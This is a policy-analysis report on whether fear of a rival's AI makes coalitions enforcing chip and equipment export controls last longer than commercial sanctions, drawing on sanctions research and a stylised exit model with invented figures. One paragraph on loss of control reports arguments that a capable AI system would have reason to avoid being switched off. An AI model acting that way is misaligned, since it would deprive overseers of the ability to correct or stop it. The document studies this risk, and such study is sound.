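# Fear of a Rival's AI and the Durability of Coalitions that Enforce AI Limits

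## Enforcement coalitions and the three fears at issue

An enforcement coalition is a group of states that jointly apply controls or penalties to make a limit hold. A limit on artificial intelligence may fall on a rival, as when several governments forbid their firms to sell advanced computer chips to China, or on the members themselves, as when states agree not to build AI systems beyond some level of capability. In both cases officials must refuse licences, inspect shipments and prosecute smugglers, and companies must forgo sales, for as long as the limit is to last. Coalitions that impose commercial sanctions must do the same work. These sanctions are trade or financial restrictions over an economic or political dispute in which members do not see their own safety at stake. Fear of a rival's AI would plausibly keep states at this work for longer, but "fear of a rival's AI" covers several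 different fears, which call for different limits.

### Why a limit on AI needs several states

The most capable AI systems run on specialised chips called AI accelerators, and a few firms in a few countries make both the chips and the machines that chipmakers use. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic-chip production at 92 percent. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, does roughly 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that joins logic and memory into a working accelerator, and a single firm supplies about 86 percent of the accelerators themselves. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Some of these shares rest on data from 2021, so they may have changed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce an AI agreement,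 describes the same pattern and adds that only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need.

The American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron lead in making the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. Japanese companies are also prominent suppliers of silicon wafers and the light-sensitive chemicals that lithography requires. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a manufacturer gains little from access to one class of machine if it lacks another essential class.

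A state can sometimes enforce a limit alone by withholding an indispensable item that it controls, but the state that most wants the limit may not control such an item. An American government that wants ASML's machines kept out of China needs the Dutch government to refuse the export, or else has to claim authority over foreign companies' sales, as Washington did in the extraterritorial controls of October 2022 that The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes. Elsewhere in the supply chain, one supplier can replace another. If an American etching tool and a Japanese one do roughly the same job, an American refusal accomplishes little unless Japan refuses too. Selling goods that another supplier has withheld is called backfill.

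A rival can also use chips that never reach its territory. A firm that cannot import accelerators may rent time on them in a foreign data centre through cloud computing. Smugglers may also send chips to the rival through a third country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the American chip controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent computing power. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. American officials have proposed rules for cloud services, but those rules would still depend on what happens in data centres and ports abroad. A working coalition therefore needs some cooperation from the countries where chips travel and operate, as well as from the countries that make them.

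*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, treats the small number of suppliers as an asset because it leaves inspectors fewer factories to watch. The paper recommends export controls on chipmaking tools to keep that number small. But with so few suppliers, a coalition could lose hardly any members and still enforce the limits.

### Enforcement fatigue

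Enforcement fatigue is the decline over time in members' willingness to bear the burdens of enforcement, which are mostly lost sales but also include the risk of retaliation and the expense of policing. A fatigued government may license exceptions to the rule, keep the rule but stop looking hard for violations, or withdraw. Exceptions and withdrawals usually leave a public trace, but lax policing often does not, so the number of years a control formally remains in place is a poor measure of how long members enforced it.

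A state may relax a control because it has tired of the cost, because it is less afraid than it was, or because it has come to think that selling serves it better. Only the first is fatigue, and the licence looks the same in every case, so an exception does not by itself show fatigue. When the United States reversed some of its semiconductor controls in 2025, security experts and former officials of the first Trump administration wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling the move "a strategic misstep". Phenomenal World (2025), which reported the letter, took the reversal as a hint that the administration had changed its theory of how to compete with China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the repeated loosening of the controls, including conditional permission to ship Nvidia's H200 chips to China,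 as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved like a government in a race.

### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Asking whether fear sustains enforcement requires an account of how a government comes to treat something as frightening. The most widely used is the theory of securitization, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Securitization begins when somebody with standing (the securitizing actor) claims that something that must be protected (the referent object) faces a threat to its survival. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor gains licence for exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not have allowed. The theory takes no position on whether the danger is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) notes that successful securitization shows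 only that the portrayal was persuasive.

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The commission was the securitizing actor, the United States was the referent object, and Congress was the audience. The danger was that China would develop AGI first, and the exceptional measure was a crash programme of a kind the country had last mounted in wartime. A recommendation alone is only a securitizing move. The review article *'Securitization' revisited* quotes the 1998 book's condition that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such".

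Acceptance is the weakest part of the theory and the part that matters most for coalitions. Critics in the same review say the book does not make clear how to recognise acceptance or which audience counts. Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 shows the difficulty: Tony Blair failed to win over public opinion but obtained Parliament's formal agreement, which was enough to act on. An enforcement coalition has more audiences to persuade. Persuading Congress does not persuade the Dutch or Japanese government, whose own firms lose the sales, and allies who face the same rival can differ in threat perception, meaning how much harm they expect from it. One scholar has proposed treating a change of policy as the sign that securitization succeeded. But if long enforcement counts as proof of fear, using fear to explain long enforcement is circular. Evidence about what governments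 feared therefore has to come from somewhere other than the controls themselves.

Official language is one such source, though a crude one. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded twenty-five American texts and found that different parts of the government talk about AI differently. The report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, refers to China 696 times. Passages about militarization make up 10.67 percent of its codings, against 1.60 percent in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, while passages about regulation make up 3.34 percent, against 20.32 percent in the order. These figures show how officials frame the subject, but they are very weak evidence of what officials would give up to enforce a limit. China's leaders also use the language of security. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*,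 argues that the central government does so to mobilise local authorities, companies, intellectuals and the public.

### The three fears

**Losing the race** is the fear that a rival state, which for American officials almost always means China, will reach some decisive capability first. The race narrative, which describes AI as a contest between states that one side will win, shapes this fear. President Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!". The fear justifies both speeding up one's own development and slowing the rival's. The Cairo Review describes American policy forming around these two aims, with support for American companies pursuing AGI and export controls to hold back China. The fear therefore gives a state reasons both to limit its rival and to resist any limit on itself.

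Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and they suspect that some American actors who promote this narrative are inflating the threat. A mistaken fear can still hold a coalition together if its members share it. But several of the indispensable suppliers do not expect to come first anyway, so they have less reason to fear coming second.

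**Facing a rival's military AI.** States may fear what a rival's armed forces and intelligence services could do with AI, even before AGI. At the 2025 Paris AI summit, in remarks quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Vice President Vance warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" and of authoritarian regimes using AI to strengthen their military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities. In the most extreme version of this fear, some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence good enough to cancel the opponent's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes. Rendall and colleagues reply that even unfounded worries of this kind could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

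Fear of a rival's weapons justifies withholding particular goods from particular users, for instance by barring the sale of chips above a performance threshold or any sale to a military buyer. In principle, these controls are narrower than those a government would want if it feared losing a general AI race, since almost any good chip in the rival's hands would then add to the danger. In practice, the same accelerator can serve a hospital or an air force, so the narrow controls tend to widen. Fear of a rival's weapons can also support mutual promises. Several nations have given assurances that humans will keep control over nuclear launch decisions, and a state can want that assurance from an enemy as much as from a friend.

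**Losing control of AI.** Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop advanced AI systems. The fear is of the technology itself, whoever builds it, including one's own laboratories. Rendall and colleagues argue that developers may specify goals badly, or training may produce goals that nobody intended. In their account, a sufficiently capable system would have reason to avoid being switched off, because that would thwart almost any goal it had, and developers who are racing have less time to find such faults and more reason to loosen their restraints. If that is right, keeping chips from a rival removes only part of the danger, because a laboratory at home could produce the same outcome. A fitting limit would cover everyone able to build such systems and include some means of checking compliance. Scholars use the term macrosecuritization for presenting a threat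 as one to all of humanity rather than to one nation.

This fear does not always lead to joint limits. In a widely read 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner used it to argue for racing, because a country with a healthy lead could use part of that lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues respond that this plan assumes that China would not launch a preventive war in the meantime and that the American government would choose to slow down once ahead. Officials within a single government also weigh the fears against each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats strategic competition and loss of control as separate dangers, and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

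### Denial and mutual restraint

The claim that fear would hold an AI coalition together depends on two questions. The first is whether fear makes enforcement last longer than it does under commercial sanctions. Showing this convincingly would require cases in which frightened members kept enforcing after members of a commercial coalition, facing comparable costs, had begun to make exceptions. The second is whether fear favours a bloc, meaning a group of allied states acting against a named target, over a universal agreement, which is open to all states, including rivals, and binds every party. Fear could make enforcement last longer and still work against a universal agreement, if it produces a durable coalition that the rival can never join.

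Both answers depend on whether the limit is denial or mutual restraint. Denial is keeping a technology from a rival without limiting oneself. The members' exporters bear the cost, and the target, which never consented, has strong reasons to smuggle, find replacement suppliers and build its own industry. Denial can also affect allies. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its most advanced AI models after the American government, citing national security authorities, ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). An order worded that way also covers citizens of allied countries.

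Mutual restraint means limits that rivals accept for themselves as well as for each other. Each party gives something up and has a stake in the rule as long as it believes the others are complying, so suspicion of cheating can end the arrangement as surely as the burden of the limits can. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft text with commentary, gives an example of possible terms. Sales of AI chips among the parties would carry a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would not, out of concern that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many more.

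Such an agreement would still involve some denial. Under the enforcement scheme in *How to Catch a GPU*, authorities would presumptively refuse any transfer of chips to states outside the regime. But those states could end their exclusion by accepting the rules that members already follow, an option that the target of pure denial lacks. Denial can also be used now for the sake of restraint later. *The Closing Window* recommends letting chipmaking equipment go only to jurisdictions likely to comply with a future verification system. But China already has an emerging chip supply chain, as the proposal for a superintelligence agreement acknowledges, and if denial speeds its growth, there will be more factories to inspect by the time the rivals negotiate.

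## How fear enters a state's decision to keep enforcing

An enforcement coalition lasts only while each member government, deciding for itself, goes on refusing licences and pursuing smugglers. A simple decision rule can show where fear enters that choice and how much difference it makes. The rule is this report's own illustration. It does not come from the sanctions literature, and all the numbers in its worked examples are invented. In any given year, a member keeps enforcing if

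F × s + P > L + R

F is the harm that the member's government fears from the rival, expressed in money so it can be compared with the costs. The variable s is the share of that harm that the member's own enforcement prevents. P is the value of any side payments the member receives for staying and any penalties it avoids. The costs are L, the value of the sales its firms lose, and R, the damage the rival does in retaliation.

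Suppose a government fears that a rival's AI will do it $60 billion of harm a year, and believes its own controls prevent half of that. The controls cost its exporters $8 billion a year, and the rival's retaliation costs another $2 billion. The government stays in the coalition without side payments because it believes it is getting $30 billion of protection for $10 billion. With commercial sanctions, the feared harm would be much smaller, and side payments or penalties would have to make up the difference.

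This form of the rule fits denial. Under mutual restraint, a member also gives up some of its own AI development, so L must include whatever it would have gained from the systems it does not build. Retaliation matters much less, because the rival has agreed to the limit. If the rival cheats, s falls, as it does when smugglers get around a policy of denial.

### Threat, free riding and side payments

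The political scientist Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory is a standard account of what goes into F. Walt argues that states ally against whichever state threatens them most, even if it isn't the most powerful. How threatening a state looks depends on its power, distance, offensive capability and perceived intentions. Advanced AI could add to a rival's power and offensive capability. Distance and perceived intentions vary from one ally to the next, so two governments with the same intelligence about Chinese AI can arrive at quite different values of F. Perceived intentions can also change quickly, after a summit or a change of leader, even if the rival's chips and weapons stay the same. But the theory concerns whom states align against, and a frightened state can instead spend more on its own forces or laboratories while still selling to the rival.

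A member may also hope to enjoy the protection while leaving enforcement to others. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, explains that sanctions usually have one leading state and that the others have an incentive to free ride on its efforts. The leader responds by linking the sanctions to other issues, offering side payments to governments that join or threatening those that refuse. Martin (1992), in *Coercive Cooperation*, describes multilateral sanctions as often the result of one state coercing its partners.

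These promises and threats count towards P only as far as the member believes them. In Martin's data on 99 sanctions cases since 1945, costly measures coincide with high levels of cooperation. She argues that a leader who has publicly accepted a heavy cost would suffer politically for backing out, so other governments take the commitment seriously. As she points out, the data include only sanctions that some state imposed, so they leave out disputes in which every state waited for another to lead. If her explanation is right, Washington weakened its requests to allies each time it loosened its chip controls.

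Fear also affects how much loss a government will accept. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) models a state that expects further conflict with the country it is sanctioning. Such a state worries about relative gains, meaning who comes out ahead, so it will sanction an adversary even when its own costs are nearly as high as the target's. It would sanction an ally only if the gap between their costs were much larger. But the target also expects further conflict and concedes little, because it fears that any concession will weaken it in the next dispute. Members of a coalition against a feared rival therefore cannot count on a quick success to end their costs. Under denial, they may be seeking only to keep the technology from the rival rather than to win a concession, and then there is no obvious point at which they can stop bearing those costs.

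### Fear against rising costs

Call the whole left side of the rule the benefit, B, and the whole right side the cost, C. Let the benefit fall at a rate d each year as fear fades, and let the cost grow at a rate g. After t years the benefit is B × e^(−dt) and the cost is C × e^(gt). The member leaves when the two are equal. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

t = ln(B/C) / (d + g)

The government in the example starts with B/C = 3. If its fear fades by 10 percent a year and its costs grow by 10 percent a year, it leaves the coalition after about 5.5 years. If its fear fades by only 5 percent a year but its costs grow by 30 percent, it leaves after about 3.1 years. It leaves sooner in the second case, despite its more durable fear, because its costs grow much faster.

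There are good reasons to expect the costs of enforcement to grow. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, describes how domestic pressure against sanctions builds. The firms that trade with the target complain first. Over time they find allies among other exporters who dislike any trade restriction, and they can also argue that the sanctions have failed to change the target's behaviour. Commercial losses can grow too, since a toolmaker such as ASML loses more sales each year if Chinese demand for its machines is rising.

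| Invented case | B/C at the start | Change in benefit per year | Growth in cost per year | Years until exit | Years until exit if initial fear is twice as great |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear fades as fast as costs grow | 3 | −10% | 10% | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| Fear fades slowly, costs soar | 3 | −5% | 30% | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Fear grows, but more slowly than costs | 3 | +5% | 10% | 22 | 36 |
| Fear keeps pace with costs | 3 | +10% | 10% | never | never |
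| Another supplier replaces the goods | 0.6 | −10% | 10% | at once | 0.9 |

Doubling the initial fear prolongs enforcement by at most ln(2)/(d + g) years, which is about 3.5 years in the first case and 2.0 in the second. The gain is smaller for members whose B includes side payments, because these do not double when fear does. In the second case, halving the growth of costs from 30 to 15 percent a year would add about 2.4 years, compared with 2.0 from doubling fear. A coalition leader with limited influence might therefore do better to compensate allied firms than to circulate more alarming intelligence.

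Under the formula, a member whose fear grows at least as fast as the cost of enforcing never leaves because of that cost. This is the strongest reason to expect AI limits to outlast commercial sanctions, since a rival's AI may become more dangerous every year, while a dispute over tariffs or expropriated property does not. The fear has to keep growing, so a single fright at the outset would not be enough.

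### Backfill and the least frightened supplier

The share of harm that a member prevents, s, can change much faster than its fear. The government in the earlier example fears harm of 60 and prevents half of it. If a supplier in another country began selling the rival most of what this government withholds, s might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The benefit would then drop from 30 to 6 while the cost remained 10. B/C would fall from 3 to 0.6, and the government would leave at once even though its fear had not changed. It would keep enforcing only if its fear rose from 60 to more than 100 or its partners paid it more than 4 a year.

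How exposed a member is to backfill depends on the goods it withholds. Drezner cites a result from trade theory that, when buyers can easily switch to another producer's goods, a sanctioning state can worsen the target's terms of trade only if it has more than half of the productive capacity. He adds that few countries have such a share and none keeps it permanently. The sole supplier of an indispensable machine is much less exposed.

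Drezner's account of the grain embargo that President Carter imposed on the Soviet Union in 1980 shows how quickly backfill can work. Eight days after the announcement, officials from Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised to limit their sales and not exploit the American refusal. Within days the Soviet government offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price. Argentina withdrew from the embargo and in April signed a five-year supply agreement. Australia and then Canada increased their sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million metric tons of grain that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office. None of this required anyone to become less afraid of the Soviet Union. The Soviet offer raised the cost of enforcing for Argentina, and Argentina's exit reduced what enforcement could achieve for everyone else. However,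 Argentina had been the most reluctant participant from the start and, as a grain exporter in the southern hemisphere, had little reason to think its survival was at stake.

A member's decision therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. When suppliers can replace one another, the one with the least fear relative to its costs determines how long the coalition lasts. Suppose the firms of two governments make interchangeable goods, and B/C starts at 3 for one government and 1.5 for the other. For both, fear fades and costs grow at 10 percent a year. The less frightened government leaves after about two years. The other still has a ratio of 2 then, but if its partner's firms begin to backfill and its own s drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the ratio falls to 0.4 and it leaves too. If it alone had controlled an irreplaceable good, it would have stayed for five and a half years.

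Drezner's statistics are consistent with this account. He analysed 110 sanctions cases from between 1914 and 1990 and found that wider cooperation went with smaller concessions from the target when no international organisation backed the sanctions, and with larger concessions when one did. Smuggling did not appear to be the main reason for the failures, because the target's economic losses rose with the number of cooperating states even without an organisation's support. He concluded that the larger problem was governments going back on their commitments, which gives a target reason to wait. He thought an organisation helps mainly by reassuring each member that the others are holding firm, which keeps s in the rule from falling. These results measure how much the target conceded, so they bear only indirectly on how long coalitions last, and organisations were involved in only twenty-four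 of the relevant cases.

### What makes fear grow or fade

A new incident, such as a cyberattack that officials trace to the rival's AI, would raise F, but costs keep growing between incidents. In the first row of the table, an incident in the third year that restored fear to its original level would postpone the member's exit from 5.5 years to 7. Repeated incidents of this kind could not keep the member in the coalition beyond the eleventh year, when the cost would exceed fear even at its original level. To keep it in longer, each incident would have to frighten the government more than the last.

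A rival that catches up is more frightening, which raises F. But if it is catching up because it has learned to make the forbidden goods itself, the member's controls prevent less of the harm, and s falls. Suppose F rises from 60 to 90 while s drops from 0.5 to 0.3. The benefit of enforcing falls from 30 to 27, so a government that is 50 percent more frightened is slightly less willing to enforce.

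False alarms reduce fear. Officials who warn that a rival is a year away from some decisive capability lose credibility when the year passes without it. An effective control can make a warning look like a false alarm, because the harm it prevents never appears and few voters can tell an averted danger from one that never existed. Fear can fade even when an attack was real but failed. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* draws on a field study and two laboratory experiments, in which people's sense of risk declined with time after a failed attack and they came to think the attempt had been less close to succeeding.

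People may also get used to a danger that persists, which psychologists call habituation. In *Habituation of Fear*, Eran-Jona, Tiargan-Orr and colleagues (2022) analysed 66 representative surveys of Jewish Israelis between 2001 and 2019, covering about 37,000 respondents and seven military conflicts. Contrary to their expectation, fewer respondents expressed fear of injury during conflicts (23 percent) than in the quieter periods between them (30 percent). Fear also drifted slowly downwards over the two decades as conflicts accumulated, though they state this trend cautiously. They suggest that conflict strengthened solidarity among Israeli Jews, so lower fear probably did not mean less willingness to make sacrifices. A government that has grown used to a rival's AI might likewise keep its controls as a matter of routine.

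### How fast public fear fades

Surveys taken after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 are the closest evidence on fear of a hostile state. The Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on foreign and defence policy, publishes an index of how seriously people in the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies and several other large countries take 32 risks. Its *Munich Security Index 2023* (2023) reports that people in five of the G7 countries ranked Russia first after the invasion, though it had not been among the top five risks in any of the seven a year earlier. Its *Munich Security Index* (2024) ranks Russia fifteenth among the concerns of the G7 publics in 2021, first in 2022 and fourth in 2023. Nearly all the indicators connected with the war had fallen by then, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Munich Security Index* (2024) article. The Odessa Journal's *Munich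 Security Index* (2025) report shows that Russia climbed back to second in 2024 and dropped to eighth in 2025, although the war had continued throughout.

The average hides large differences between allies. In the latest of these surveys, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2025), Russia fell from second place to fifteenth in both the United States and Canada within a year. It fell from first to third in Britain and from second to fourth in Germany, and stayed fourth in Japan. If these governments had shared their citizens' fears, a coalition whose members mostly had fairly similar fears would have had very different ones a year later, and its leader's fear would have dropped furthest.

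Ranks do not give a value for d, because one risk can fall in the list when another rises. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index* (2025) found that the perceived risk from the United States rose sharply in Germany and Canada after Donald Trump's election. That new worry could lower Russia's rank even if people feared Russia as much as before. But the perceived seriousness of the Russian threat also declined in every country surveyed in 2025, so the new worry does not fully explain Russia's lower rank. People still considered Russia a far greater risk than they had in 2021.

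Research on terrorism comes closer to giving a rate at which fear fades. *Mental health and resiliency following 44 months of terrorism*, based on a national sample of Israelis, reports that 47 percent felt their own lives were in danger, about 13 percent lower than two years before. The share fell by roughly 7 percent a year if that means 13 percent, or 12 percent a year if it means 13 percentage points. Both are near the 10 percent in the first worked example, which gives some reason to think that the invented figure is not absurd, though the share of people who feel endangered is a different quantity from the harm that a government fears. Attacks had also become less frequent, and there were more guards outside restaurants, so habituation cannot explain the whole decline. *Alert but less alarmed* describes survey results from Australia, where the perceived likelihood of an attack peaked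 and then declined after the Bali bombings of 2002 and 2005, and declined faster the second time. Between 2007 and 2010, Australians became slightly more likely to expect an attack but worried less about becoming victims themselves.

American fear of terrorism, by contrast, grew. Nautilus' *This Is Why Americans Are Irrationally Anxious About Terrorism* reports that the share of Americans worried that they or a relative would become a victim rose from 35 percent in 2002 to 49 percent in 2015. No attack on the scale of September 11, 2001 had followed, and official warnings had become rarer, as the Cato Institute's *Why Are Americans Still So Afraid of Islamist Terrorism* points out. Deaths in the United States from Islamist-linked terrorism averaged six a year. Fear caused by a vivid event can evidently last for more than a decade with little to sustain it. Governments' fear of AI has so far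 come mostly from forecasts, and it is unknown whether forecasts can cause fear that lasts as long.

The Russian figures suggest a third pattern, in which fear falls steeply from its peak and then settles well above its original level. This would be better for a coalition than a steady decline. If the example government lost a third of its fear soon after the start and none afterwards, with costs growing at 10 percent a year, it would stay for about 6.9 years instead of 5.5. After the early drop, only its growing costs would bring it closer to leaving.

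All of these surveys polled the public, who do not decide on export licences. Officials read classified assessments and may stay worried after voters have stopped worrying, or may never have shared the voters' alarm. Public fear matters to the extent that it helps politicians defend the losses they impose on exporters.

### Domestic lobbies, habit and alliance pressure

The rule treats a government as a single decision-maker that weighs national gains and losses. L includes lost sales but doesn't show who loses them. A few large exporters can organise against a control more easily than the general public can organise in favour of it, so a government may leave the coalition even when the total benefit of staying exceeds the total cost. Mansfield's *International Institutions and Economic Sanctions* (1995), a review of two books on multilateral sanctions, argues that the effect of an international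 institution depends partly on its members' domestic politics, and that interest groups may capture the institution itself. Fear can also reduce business opposition to controls. Michael Mastanduno, whose book is one of the two, found that when Washington favoured economic warfare against the Soviet Union, American firms went along with it because they had little business in the Eastern bloc and did not want to look friendly to the enemy.

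Bureaucratic habit helps preserve a limit, at least on paper. Once a control is in force, licensing officers keep applying it until someone makes the effort to repeal it. Mansfield notes that unhappy members of CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc, could relax their enforcement without leaving. The exit time in the formula may be the year when inspections slacken, even if formal withdrawal comes much later or never.

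Alliance pressure appears in the rule only as payments and penalties, but governments also value the alliance or organisation itself. Drezner says that leaving an ad hoc coalition affects only the dispute at hand, while defying an organisation's mandate also damages the organisation. In 1993 and 1994, Japan's government hesitated to impose sanctions on North Korea, partly because of embarrassing financial links between Japanese political parties and an association of Korean residents. Drezner cites Jennifer Lind's judgement that any domestic harm from confronting the association would have been small compared with the harm from affronting the United Nations.

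The pressure that a leader can apply also depends on how its allies see it. Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) reports that people in nearly all the countries surveyed regard the United States as a more serious risk than they did a year earlier. Japan, one of the main suppliers of chipmaking equipment, was an exception, and the Netherlands was not surveyed. Allied governments might comply more readily if they fear a partner's penalties, but they might also trust its promises less and find that voters reward them for refusing.

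## Whether security sanctions last longer than commercial ones

If fear prolongs enforcement, sanctions over security disputes should outlast sanctions over trade or expropriated property. Researchers have gathered several hundred cases for studying how sanctions end, but a long-lasting sanction isn't necessarily a sign of a determined coalition. It can last just as easily because the target, the state it is aimed at, is stubborn, or because the sender, the state or organisation that imposed it, hasn't bothered to repeal it.

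### How sanctions end

*International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (2023) introduces a dataset of 399 sanctions by the United States, the European Union, the United Nations and regional organisations that were in place in 1990 or began later. Senders had lifted more than 73 percent of them by 2018. Fewer than a third of cases end with the target complying completely, according to *The Termination of International Sanctions*, a summary by GIGA, the German institute where the dataset's compilers work. Together, these figures imply that senders lifted at least two-fifths of all the sanctions without getting everything they had demanded. Not all of these cases reflect enforcement fatigue, because some targets made partial concessions and some senders changed their aims.

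Some sanctions were still in force in 2018, so their final length was unknown. Counting one that began in 2015 as a three-year sanction would make the average too low. Researchers therefore use hazard models, which estimate the chance that a sanction ends in a given year if it has survived until then. An unfinished sanction adds its years of survival to the estimate without counting as an ending. In *Political Institutions, Coercive Diplomacy, and the Duration of Economic Sanctions*, McGillivray and Stam (2004) fitted such a model to 47 sanctions with 272 observations and found that a change of leader strongly affects duration only in nondemocratic states. In their theory, duration depends on whose support a leader needs, and a new autocrat may rely on quite different people from the last one.

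Sanctions can end because the target complies or because the sender gives up, and a single hazard rate combines the two. *The termination of international sanctions* (Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest, 2020) uses a competing-risks model to estimate a separate hazard for each. Targets were significantly more likely to comply when their economies were weak and their politics volatile. Senders were more likely to give up when they were politically aligned with the target and when their own leadership changed. The leadership result seems to conflict with McGillivray and Stam's finding about democracies, since many senders are democracies. But the earlier study had far fewer cases and measured how long sanctions lasted regardless of which side gave way, which could easily hide an effect on capitulation alone.

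The question of fear requires separating sanctions that end because the sender gives up from those that end because the target yields. If each year the sender gives up with probability p and the target yields with probability q, half of all sanctions will have ended after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p − q) years.

| Invented case | Sender gives up, per year | Target yields, per year | Years until half have ended |
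|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial dispute | 10% | 5% | 4.3 |
| More determined sender | 5% | 5% | 6.6 |
| More stubborn target | 10% | 2% | 5.4 |
| Both | 5% | 2% | 9.6 |
| Denial, with no concession to win | 10% | 0% | 6.6 |

A more stubborn target makes sanctions last about a year longer, even though the sender's resolve is the same. Drezner's model predicts that adversaries will be more stubborn, so sanctions against them could outlast commercial ones without the sender being any more willing to bear the cost. Denial is an extreme case because there is no concession to win, and the controls would last as long as those of a sender with half the tendency to give up. Testing whether fear sustains enforcement requires looking at the sender's side of the model alone.

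The nearest thing to evidence that security objectives delay capitulation is the effect of political alignment. If senders give up sooner on states they are aligned with, they presumably hold out longer against states they distrust, as one would expect if fear helps. But a government can be at odds with another over human rights or trade without feeling endangered by it. Caetano, Galego and Caleiro (2023) also model compliance and capitulation separately, and they include the objectives of sanctions among the possible causes, which any comparison of security with commercial disputes requires. They too find that the two outcomes have different determinants. This confirms that the two should be analyzed separately, but it does not establish that a security objective delays capitulation.

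Krustev and Morgan (2011) point out in *Ending Economic Coercion* that bargaining between sender and target is a poor explanation for why long sanctions episodes end, since governments that want to save costs ought to settle early. Changes in the ruling coalition, the other common explanation, do little to explain very short episodes, which leave hardly any time for a coalition to change.

### Which disputes lead to sanctions, and which sanctions are enforced

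Governments tend to impose sanctions in disputes they already care about, which can bias comparisons of how long sanctions last. Suppose governments impose sanctions in the ten most bitter of a hundred trade disputes, but in eighty of a hundred security disputes. A dataset of sanctions will then compare the worst trade disputes with fairly ordinary security disputes, and the security sanctions may look no more durable even if fear does prolong enforcement. The bias can also run the other way. Governments might hesitate to provoke a dangerous rival and act only when thoroughly alarmed, in which case long security sanctions would reflect a commitment that existed before the sanctions began. Martin warns that her data leave out disputes in which no state took the lead, and the same problem arises here.

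Sanctions with different purposes also differ in cost. *International Sanctions Termination* cites Western arms embargoes on China as an example of measures that have lasted for decades. Western governments imposed them over human rights, after the Chinese army suppressed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, but have since acquired security reasons to keep them. An arms embargo also costs far less than a general ban on trade. An analyst who coded the embargoes as security sanctions would find them durable, while one who coded them by their original purpose would draw the opposite lesson.

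The other difficulty is that sanctions can remain law after governments stop enforcing them. Grauvogel and Attia (2020), in *How do international sanctions end?*, criticise existing datasets for treating a sanction as a single event, and use the cases of Zimbabwe and Iran to argue for studying termination as a process. Governments ease sanctions, leave them alone and tighten them again, and a record with one start date and one end date misses these changes. A member could reach its exit time, as the formula defines it, without the data recording it.

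### Iraq, 1990–2003

On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United Nations Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. After the war, Resolution 687 of April 1991 tied the end of the ban on Iraqi exports to the removal of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Few sanctions have had a clearer security purpose. They had no expiry date, and ending them required a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto. The United States and Britain could therefore keep the sanctions legally in force even if the other three wanted to end them.

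Meanwhile the Council relaxed the legal restrictions. In December 1996 Iraq began selling oil under the Oil-for-Food Programme. The proceeds went into a UN-controlled account, and Iraq could spend them on food, medicine and other civilian goods. The Council at first allowed sales of up to $2 billion every six months. It raised the limit in 1998 and abolished it in December 1999.

By then the permanent members were divided over Iraq. The United States and Britain bombed the country in December 1998, and France withdrew from the air patrols it had flown with them. A year later France, Russia and China abstained when the Council created a new weapons inspection body. Russian and French aircraft flew to Baghdad in September 2000, and late that year Syria began importing Iraqi oil by pipeline outside the UN programme.

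A UN inquiry into the programme, led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reported in 2005 that Iraq had sold about $64 billion of oil legally. It estimated that the Iraqi government earned a further $11 billion or so from oil smuggling over the whole period of the sanctions, and $1.8 billion from surcharges and kickbacks that it demanded from companies trading within the programme. This illicit income was about a fifth of the value of the legal sales. More than 2,200 companies had paid kickbacks.

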